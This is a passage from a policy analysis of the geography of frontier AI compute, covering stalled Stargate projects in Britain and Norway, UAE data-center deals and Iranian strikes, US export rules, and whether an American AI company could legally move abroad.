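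The complaint about energy is believable. British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as American, according to The Next Web, although other estimates put it closer to three times. In the Carnegie model, paying four times the American price for electricity would cut the value of a 100-megawatt site by about $1.3 billion. The wait for a grid connection in Britain was already years long when requests tripled, from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025.

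Copyright is a less convincing reason. Britain's unsettled rules mainly concern training, and OpenAI planned to use these chips to run models it had already trained. Parliament could pass a law covering models trained elsewhere, but OpenAI would face the same problem selling ChatGPT in Britain with or without a data center there.

OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to cut uncertain projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that OpenAI's planned infrastructure spending had fallen from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. Some British customers may also have needed the project less by then. OpenAI had offered them UK data residency separately from Stargate since October 2025, according to its *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI*.

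The plan may never have been very firm. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a Guardian investigation which found that OpenAI apparently did not visit a key site before the announcement. A Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), adds that British officials hurried the companies into a deal before Trump's visit, and that £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential" investment the government advertised was purely hypothetical. Nscale said one of its executives had been to the area. OpenAI repeated its April statement when the Guardian asked about the site visit, so the project was still on hold in July.

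### Microsoft leaves Loughton

In September 2025 Microsoft committed to a site that Nscale was to build at Loughton, near London, with 23,040 Nvidia chips and 50 megawatts of power. Nscale called it Britain's largest AI supercomputer and promised the chips for early 2027. The Guardian later found the site in use as a scaffolding yard, with no evidence of construction.

Microsoft withdrew from the delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex, in October 2026 (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*). Patrizio attributes the decision to the wait for power (*Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, 2026). The site might not get enough power from the grid until the early or mid-2030s (Slashdot, *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up*, 2026). By then Microsoft would have replaced the planned chips at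 least once.

The government has tried to remove this obstacle by naming five AI Growth Zones, where large data centers will get faster connections and cheaper power, and by telling local authorities to give substantial weight to the national need for data centers. It estimates that Britain will need about 6 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from 2 gigawatts now. Yet Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, found that much of the existing capacity sits unused. Britain seems to have enough data center space in general but too few sites with enough power for AI.

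### Stargate Norway

Norway has the cheap electricity that Britain lacks. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, its first Stargate project in Europe, at Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle. The site was planned to have 230 megawatts of hydroelectric power and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would each own half the site, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers. Norway's digitalization minister laid the foundation stone in November, according to Eidum (2025), in *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*.

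OpenAI wanted about half of the capacity at Stargate Norway, but it couldn't agree on terms with Nscale and never signed a lease, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment there. OpenAI said it was "moving ahead" in Norway and would get computing power through Microsoft, from which it had already promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services.

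Aker and Nscale folded their joint venture into Nscale in March 2026, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. By September the contractor Hent had agreed to construct three buildings totaling 100 megawatts and planned to finish in 2027, according to Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. The Narvik data center is still being built, but that schedule makes the original target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 look out of reach.

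OpenAI backed away from both Britain and Norway within a week, although power in Norway costs less than a quarter of what it does in Britain. Electricity prices therefore can't fully explain its retreat from Europe, and its smaller budget was probably a major reason. Microsoft took more capacity in Narvik, Norway, and gave up on Loughton, England, which fits Carnegie's finding that companies go where they can get power soon.

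Nscale, a British company with a Norwegian main shareholder, is helping to keep frontier AI in America through its largest known deal with a frontier developer. According to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad (2026), it agreed in August 2026 to supply Anthropic with about 460 megawatts for six years from a site in West Virginia, in a contract worth $45 billion. The contract covers twice the power planned for the first stage at Narvik.

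### Whether any of these sites would train frontier models

None of the companies announced these projects as sites for frontier training. OpenAI described Stargate UK as a place to run its models, and Microsoft wanted Loughton for its Azure cloud service. Even the full version of Stargate UK, with 31,000 chips, would have had less than a third as many as OpenAI's campus in Abilene was running by December 2025.

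Narvik is a less clear case. With 100,000 chips it would have matched Abilene at that time, so it could have handled a large training run. But OpenAI emphasized start-ups, researchers and customers in northern Europe in its announcement, and it wanted only half of the site. Microsoft could use its chips there for training, though it has not announced plans to.

The sizes of the sites and the companies' stated reasons for building them both suggest that the sites are meant for inference, although companies may have withheld training plans for security reasons. So far, these projects in allied countries have moved little frontier development out of the United States.

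### A compute coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want allied countries to host much more AI infrastructure. They propose a loose network of democracies that would build, use and govern advanced AI together. It would have no formal organization, and members would not have to agree on every AI policy. They could quickly approve one another's data center investments, invest jointly in critical minerals, work together on AI security and adopt common rules for reporting incidents.

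The United States would gain sites and electricity it may not be able to find at home. It generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than half of China's 9,500. The coalition would generate well over China's total if it included India as well as the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia. Allies could also contribute money. Norway's government pension fund, for example, is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main investment fund. The allies would get tax revenue, a share of the profits and more influence over how companies develop AI.

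The comparison of national electricity totals overstates the coalition's position, because a data center in Frankfurt can't run on Canadian hydropower. Members would still have to connect each site to a local grid, which takes longer in most member countries than in the United States.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also hope that spreading construction over many countries would reduce public opposition, because no country would feel it carried the whole burden. This might work, but the British government published its covenant in response to growing local opposition when the country had only 2 gigawatts of data centers. People who object to a data center are usually thinking about their own town, so building others abroad may not reduce their opposition.

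Allies would also need an assurance of continued access to American models. Otherwise they might provide land and power for the models and still lose access if Washington sent another letter restricting it.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to protect the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centers. Countries that sign its declaration agree to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and look for joint projects. The declaration is not a treaty, and it does not promise members chips or access to models.

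At a June 2026 meeting, the administration announced plans to expand Pax Silica (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). By the end of that month, it had 24 members, including the EU, and 35 nations had endorsed a joint statement on AI (The Sentinel, *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). The members include Qatar and the UAE, so it is broader than the club of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues have in mind. They call Pax Silica a good first step but suspect that the administration is looking mainly to the Gulf for data centers.

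In November ten of the members, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Fewer than half of the members signed, although the text is fairly mild. It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

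Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of who will pay for and monitor these plans. The fund would equal about 0.04 percent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. It might help a mine or a port, but it won't change where companies build data centers.

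Washington gets partners for its campaign against smuggling and some help reducing its reliance on Chinese minerals. Members can attend the meetings and have a better chance of American investment, but they are not exempt from American controls. Singapore was among the first to sign the declaration, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added it to the list of countries that need a license for AI chips. The EU joined the same month it lost its newly negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos.

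### Doubts about American reliability

Allied governments had reason to worry before June. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. European officials still saw that an American political decision could affect email at an institution in the Netherlands.

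In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, but he withdrew the threat within days. The eight included Britain, Finland, France, Germany and Norway, which are among the favored allies to which American companies can send AI chips without a license. Ten months later he threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad and to block one in Finland.

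Phillips-Robins and colleagues say allies' worries are understandable but consider American technology, money and leadership indispensable. They are right about chips, since Europe makes no equivalent. Their argument is weaker for models, because a government that distrusts the United States can use open-weight ones, though most of the best are Chinese, which raises other concerns.

### European gigafactories and Gulf money

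The EU's main alternative is a program of "AI gigafactories," large computing centers with about 100,000 chips each, to be built with public and private money. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month Abilene got its first Nvidia chips. A year later, it had repeatedly delayed the formal call for proposals, and no construction had started. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, up from an earlier maximum of five.

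If all seven centers reach the intended size, they will have 700,000 chips, about 12 percent of what Nvidia is making in 2026. That would be enough to support European researchers and perhaps a serious European developer, but it would not bring Europe level with the United States. The centers would probably run on American chips and may have American companies among their users. OpenAI has expressed interest in joining consortiums that bid to build the centers.

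Some allies hope to gain independence by working with one another. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has called for coalitions of middle powers, and countries that can't afford a frontier cluster alone might share one. One country would have to host it, and the others would depend on that country's courts and power grid. Many might prefer this to dependence on Washington, but a shared cluster would take years to build.

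France has found a faster source of money in the Gulf. It is pursuing a data center venture worth more than $30 billion with MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The French AI developer Mistral and Nvidia are partners in a planned campus near Paris that could reach 1.4 gigawatts, several times the size of the Narvik project. The site would be under French law and a French company would train models there, but France would rely on Nvidia for chips and on Abu Dhabi for much of the money.

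## The Gulf: large deals, American conditions and a war

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is investing in data centers in France while building a much larger complex in Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi campus is the fullest test so far of building frontier facilities outside the United States and its closest allies, because it combines frontier scale, American chips and a local owner. Iran was firing missiles and drones at the UAE ten months after the American and Emirati governments announced the campus.

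### What the Gulf offers and what worries Washington

Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over $1 trillion, and a few members of the ruling family strongly influence how they invest it. One of them, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and national security adviser. He also controls G42, the AI company leading the project, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. A small circle in Abu Dhabi can make decisions for which an American developer would have to win over a utility, a county board and its lenders separately. This helps explain why the UAE builds so quickly.

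The UAE also has gas, sunshine and the 5.6-gigawatt Barakah nuclear plant. But at its full size of five gigawatts, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

American officials have worried for years about G42's ties to China. The company used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It said in early 2024 that it had sold those shares, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

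The UAE also has a record of electronic surveillance. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the country hack the phones of dissidents and journalists. Later that year The New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool, which its developers denied. A government with this record may want to see the data passing through a local data center.

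The location was also known to be dangerous. Gulf states marketed themselves as safe havens, but in January 2022 Yemen's Iran-backed Houthis killed three people in Abu Dhabi with missiles and drones.

### The agreements of May 2025

The two governments announced the campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. They planned a ten-square-mile site with five gigawatts of capacity. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that was to have 200 megawatts running in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. G42 is paying for the cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*.

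The full gigawatt should be ready in early 2028, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s and a capital cost of $37.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it is enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The site would provide the equivalent of about one H100 for every five or six residents, so local customers seem unlikely to need all of it.

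Stargate UAE would be large enough for a serious training run but would hold only a small share of the world's compute. If the world total keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to around 160 million by early 2028, and the cluster will hold a little over 1 percent of it. Even five such clusters would hold far less than the 25 percent that Aschenbrenner imagined Gulf states seizing.

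Washington attached conditions to the chip sales. According to press reports at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep the chips from reaching others.

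The split of the chips protects American interests more than the other conditions do, because an American operator can choose the staff and keep the encryption keys in the United States. Stargate UAE, the best-known part of the campus, may not get the full benefit, because Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips there rather than an American company.

The promise of matching investment is harder to value. A lack of power and local permits delays American data centers more than a lack of money does, so some Emirati money will probably replace other investors' money in projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

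The export approvals came slowly at first.

| Date | Recipient | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Chips equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company | The same as G42 |
| July 2026 | The UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | AI chips for the UAE without a license |

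The 35,000 chips approved for G42 were about a third of the 100,000 it had expected each year. In Carnegie's financial model, a 100-megawatt site holds about 39,000 chips of the previous generation, so 35,000 would have filled less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

Saudi Arabia has similar advantages but is at an earlier stage. In May 2025 it announced a project to reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. By September 2026 Humain was planning more than 6 gigawatts and trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). If a gigawatt costs as much there as in Abu Dhabi, the plan would cost nearly $230 billion, and the $2.5 billion would cover about 1 percent of it.

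### Who needs a license for the UAE now

Accounts of the July 2026 rule disagree about how freely the UAE can buy AI chips. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the rule lets the Emirati government obtain them without a license. Squire Patton Boggs objects in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that such reports mistake wider exceptions for an end to license requirements.

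The official text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), shows that both are partly right. BIS moved the UAE out of group D:4 and into A:5, the group with the most favorable treatment. This would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of buyers from it.

| Buyer in the UAE | License for AI chips | Conditions |
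|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | No | Includes their subsidiaries |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Everyone else | Yes | Can ask BIS to add them to the list |

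Most of the companies likely to build a frontier facility in Abu Dhabi are therefore exempt from the general rule that AI chips for the Gulf need a license. The main exception is Anthropic, which is not on the list. The final recipient and every end user must be approved, so one unlisted partner can bring back the license requirement.

G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by April 6 or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. If registering in Delaware is enough, Sheikh Tahnoun could keep control and little would change. If G42 needs American owners, foreigners would own much of the UAE's national AI company. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to be ready about a year after the deadline, so many of the chips would arrive after it has passed.

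A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which help review ordinary licenses, have no formal role. This makes the process quicker but gives fewer officials a chance to object.

The November rule left some doubt about companies outside the list. As Morrison Foerster explains, it deleted the worldwide license requirement that BIS had relied on for the UAE and restored the older requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE is no longer in D:4 and is not one of the five newly restricted countries, so someone could argue that any company may now send AI chips there.

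That reading is probably wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the new requirements as additions to the current ones. In July it had also named the UAE in a separate provision on less powerful AI chips, and it would make little sense to restrict those chips but not more powerful ones. The July arrangement most likely still applies, though an exporter with an unlisted customer should ask BIS first. The approved American companies need no license on either reading.

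Approved buyers still face restrictions on how they use the chips. G42 or Microsoft, for example, would need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Saudi buyers have no comparable list and still need licenses, although the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf partners.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf neighbors that host American forces. On March 1 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Another drone came down near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

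Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. Amazon had three zones in the UAE, and the attack knocked out most of the service in two of them, including storage and computing. Emirati banks and payment companies reported outages. Customers who had copied their systems to a second zone could lose both copies at once.

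In September, more than six months after the attack, Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted, according to The Straits Times. The Russian news agency Prime (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the damaged sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still mostly out of action. Amazon had advised customers to move their data to other regions and had not given a date for finishing the repairs.

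In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. The base may bring air defenses closer to the site, but it also gives Iran another reason to fire at the area.

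### What war does to the returns

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would turn the UAE site's 3.5 percent advantage over the American one into a 1.7 percent disadvantage, and a long war would turn it into a 7.8 percent disadvantage. On a $10 billion site, those disadvantages are about $170 million and $780 million. A three-month delay in the United States would cost close to the first amount, and an 18-month delay would cost somewhat more than the second.

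A company whose site took a direct hit could lose much more. At the model's peak revenue, six months offline would cost as much as $1.2 billion, not counting repairs. This is worse than opening six months late, because a company that opens late can buy its chips later, while chips that survive an attack become outdated as they sit unused.

Insurance can spread this risk, but ordinary property policies exclude war, and the owner has to buy separate cover at a price that can change quickly. A rough calculation shows how much the price matters. By Epoch AI's estimate, 100 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost about $3.8 billion, so each percentage point of annual premium would cost $38 million. Over the model's 12 years, discounted at 6 percent a year, that adds up to:

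$38 million × 8.4 ≈ $320 million

An extra war premium of just over 1 percent a year would eliminate the UAE's peacetime advantage of about $350 million, even if no drone ever reached the site. For the full gigawatt, a 1 percent premium would be about $380 million a year, more than half the cost of its electricity at the model's American price.

### The new design

By September the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, according to the six people who spoke to Reuters. The first gigawatt would go ahead near the air base with some added protection. The other four would probably be split among several sites around the country.

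Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, which the UAE has in its north and northeast. The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their signals. Blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling are likely too. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

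Construction has continued. On December 8, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test their systems, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Crews were also preparing for the next phase. Khazna will soon deliver a 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Khazna had planned that site before the war, so it is not evidence that the dispersal has begun.

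The buildings were ready 19 months after the announcement, which is fast, especially for a country under attack. G42 then had only a few weeks left to meet its target of having 200 megawatts in operation in 2026.

### OpenAI's missing lease

G42 has finished the buildings, but OpenAI, its main American customer, may not have committed to using them. In mid-September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease and that its part of the deal appeared to be on hold after the attacks on Amazon, according to Prime. OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's questions. A few days earlier it had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can help plan a building for months before it signs a lease.

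OpenAI is still active in Abu Dhabi. Chief executive Sam Altman signed four agreements there at the start of November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). They cover energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Epoch AI still listed OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE on November 18, but as far as is publicly known, OpenAI had not signed a lease by early December.

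The war is an obvious reason for OpenAI to wait, but it may not be the only one. In April, when it was cutting its spending plans, OpenAI had already backed away from sites in Britain and Norway, which were not under attack. Waiting also improves OpenAI's bargaining position, because G42 has already paid for the buildings. If OpenAI never signs, G42 can use the computing power itself or offer it to Microsoft or another approved company.

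Combs (2026) reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a forum in June predicted major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. That prediction has so far been right about sales and investment. A long lease is a better test of confidence, because the tenant must keep paying for years whatever happens in the region.

### Which fears came true

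Before 2026, opponents of building in the Gulf worried mostly that host governments might steal models or seize chips. The serious damage, which no contract with Abu Dhabi could have prevented, came instead from a third country that wanted to hurt both the host and the United States.

There is no public evidence that the UAE has stolen model weights or seized American chips. This is only mildly reassuring, because no frontier cluster was running there to seize, and a successful theft would probably stay secret. The UAE will first be seriously tested when American developers put their newest models on G42's machines.

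The UAE and the United States have started to depend on each other. The UAE relies on Washington for chips and has to satisfy BIS again by April. But in the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's help during the war with Iran as one reason to loosen export controls, so the UAE got better access to AI chips partly for reasons unrelated to how well it protects them. OpenAI may soon ask Gulf funds for billions of dollars while deciding whether to rent from a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls.

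The American conditions have worked better than critics of the Gulf might have expected. The UAE agreed to reduce its ties with China, and BIS praised the country's export controls and keeps an officer there to monitor trade. But BIS had political reasons to be generous, so its praise is weaker evidence than an independent inspection would be.

### Whether dispersal and air defense are enough

Spreading capacity across many sites limits the damage from a single strike. If the UAE built its remaining four gigawatts as forty sites of 100 megawatts, a drone that disabled one site would remove 2.5 percent of that capacity. Insurers would also find it easier to cover many sites worth $4 billion each than a single campus worth $150 billion.

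Amazon's zones were in separate buildings, yet Iran disabled two of them on the same day. Spreading sites out protects well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but less well against an enemy that can strike several sites. Every part of the UAE is within range of Iranian missiles.

Dispersal also makes air defense harder, because forty sites need more launchers, radars and crews than one campus does. If defenders stop 95 percent of incoming drones, an attacker that sends 20 at one site can still expect one to get through. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, and a simple attack drone perhaps 1 percent of that. The owner of a $4 billion data center would gladly pay the difference, but money can't quickly replace interceptors when the stock runs out, and the government will also want to protect airports, desalination plants and cities.

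Putting a data center underground would protect its chips, which are most of the investment, better than it would protect the service. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a 100-megawatt site inside a mountain has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling equipment on the surface. Its power also comes in on lines from outside. An attacker could shut the site down by hitting the cooling equipment or the power lines, though the owner could repair a cooling plant much sooner than it could replace tens of thousands of chips.

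These measures suit customer inference best. A company could divide its customers among many small sites in the UAE, keep spare capacity in Europe or India, and move the work when an attack begins. Frontier training is much harder to spread over several sites, and the draft SL5 standard would make it harder still. A developer that wanted to train its best model in the UAE would probably choose the big cluster beside the air base, which is the only site Iran has already marked on a map.

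## Whether an American AI company could leave the United States

An American developer that rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi is still an American company. Its executives, its bank accounts and most of its computing power are in the United States, and it has to obey the Commerce Department wherever its servers are. To leave, it would have to move enough of its business abroad that the US government could no longer give it orders. No frontier developer has announced a plan to do this, but the events of 2026 gave Anthropic reasons to consider it.

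### Why a company might want to go

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by suggesting he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies, to compel the company, according to Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five-year existence* (2026). On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. The Commerce Department's order against its two newest models followed in June.

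Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures and won in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which described the government's record as "slim" (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). The judge found the measures illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), though a narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court in late August. A company with a strong case may therefore do better to stay and sue.

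Regulation is the other likely motive for leaving. A company that expects Congress to limit large training runs might prefer a country without such limits. But Congress could also ban the sale in the United States of any model whose developer ignored the limits, so the company might have to give up its American customers to avoid them.

A company can move more or less of itself, and even a complete departure would leave it exposed.

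| Move | What goes abroad | What Washington could still cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Building a site in Norway | Some compute | Nearly everything, because the company is still American |
| Moving the headquarters to London and renting chips in Texas | The legal home and some executives | Compute, American customers, American banks |
| Moving the whole company | Compute, money, code and staff | New chips, American customers, American banks |

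### The case that Washington would stop it

Anders Woodruff made the case in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from an AI safety research group. It appeared on February 26, 2026, the day before the government's first measures against Anthropic. The argument runs as follows:

1. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, money, intellectual property and people.
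2. Export law lets the government stop the chips.
3. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners, and a company can't move abroad without such transactions.
4. The president can use both powers without a new act of Congress.
5. The government would find out in time, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the move.
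6. A company that left its American assets behind would lose its place at the frontier.

Woodruff expects the reaction to an AI company leaving the United States to be like the one Lockheed Martin would face if it announced a move to Canada. Blocking the move would be easier than nationalizing the company. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would allow a president to take over a company have expired.

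### Stopping the chips

Export law supports the second step. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, taking a chip out of the country counts as exporting it, even if the company keeps the chip. An American company currently needs no license to send AI chips to its own site in Britain or Canada, but BIS could require one immediately with a private letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The letter would also be hard to challenge, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies. In the case Anthropic won against the Pentagon, a judge could examine the government's record.

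If OpenAI or Anthropic left the United States, they would have few chips to take with them, because they rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. They would have to buy or rent chips abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could block that too. BIS can add a foreign company to its Entity List, and suppliers then need a license to sell to it. BIS listed Huawei in 2019 and a year later extended the restriction to chips made abroad with American equipment. TSMC then stopped taking Huawei's orders.

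A frontier AI company couldn't move its chips abroad by smuggling them. Woodruff notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need millions. Moving even one million in batches of 3,000 would take more than 330 shipments, and officials can easily watch the data centers the chips would come from.

### Freezing the money

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 sets two conditions that the government could have trouble meeting. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. The president can then block dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it.

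Because a company in San Francisco is not a foreign threat, the government would have to argue that the threat was foreign control of the company's technology. Courts rarely second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. The foreign interest would be easy to show once the company signed a lease in Toronto or made a deal with a British bank. Being incorporated in the United States is not a defense. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld a freeze on the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners stood to benefit from them.

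In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but it left alone the act's powers to block imports and prohibit transactions. Chief Justice John Roberts gave both as examples of what the act allows, and called tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from them. Woodruff also reads the ruling as being about taxes, not outright restrictions.

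A company's lawyers could still cite the part of Roberts's opinion that says a president who claims an extraordinary power needs clear permission from Congress, even in an emergency. They could argue that this applies because using IEEPA to keep an American company in the country would be new. But only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, and IEEPA explicitly lets the president block transactions, while it doesn't mention a power to set tariffs.

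Even a company that won in court might win too late. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but they stayed in force during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Supreme Court didn't rule until almost nine months later. A developer whose bank accounts were frozen for that long, while the world's AI compute doubled, would probably lose its place at the frontier.

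### Copying the weights

Woodruff is less convincing on intellectual property. The essay treats moving it as illegal, but a company can now ordinarily copy model weights to Britain without a license. Two terabytes of weights would take less than half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit link:

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes

IEEPA may not help the government here. The Berman Amendment prevents the president from using the act to stop exports of "informational materials," such as books, films and recordings. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. According to Harvard Law Review, the amendment arguably covers Fable and its answers too. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion Legaltech made that argument in its lawsuit over the June order and said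 the order went beyond both IEEPA and the 2018 export law.

The government could argue that weights do work when someone runs them, which makes them more like a machine than a book. The Treasury Department has traditionally applied the exception only to material that already exists, so it might not protect a model still in training. The exception also does not cover some information that the government controls for national security reasons. No court appears to have decided whether the exception protects model weights.

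Export law is the better tool for this purpose. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A letter naming one model could also cover copies already abroad. The June order required licenses for reexports and transfers within foreign countries, as well as for exports, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

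But if a company copied its weights to London before the letter arrived, the government couldn't get them back and could only punish what people did with them afterward. Violating an export order or an IEEPA order can mean up to 20 years in prison, so executives would have to be very sure they had moved the weights in time. The company would then have an aging model and no large cluster to train its next one. It could also publish its weights, since export rules generally don't cover published technology, but then every competitor would have them too.

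### Whether the government would really do it

One objection is that the US government might let an AI company leave, since it has been relaxed about AI chip exports. It has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China and let American companies send chips to the UAE without a license.

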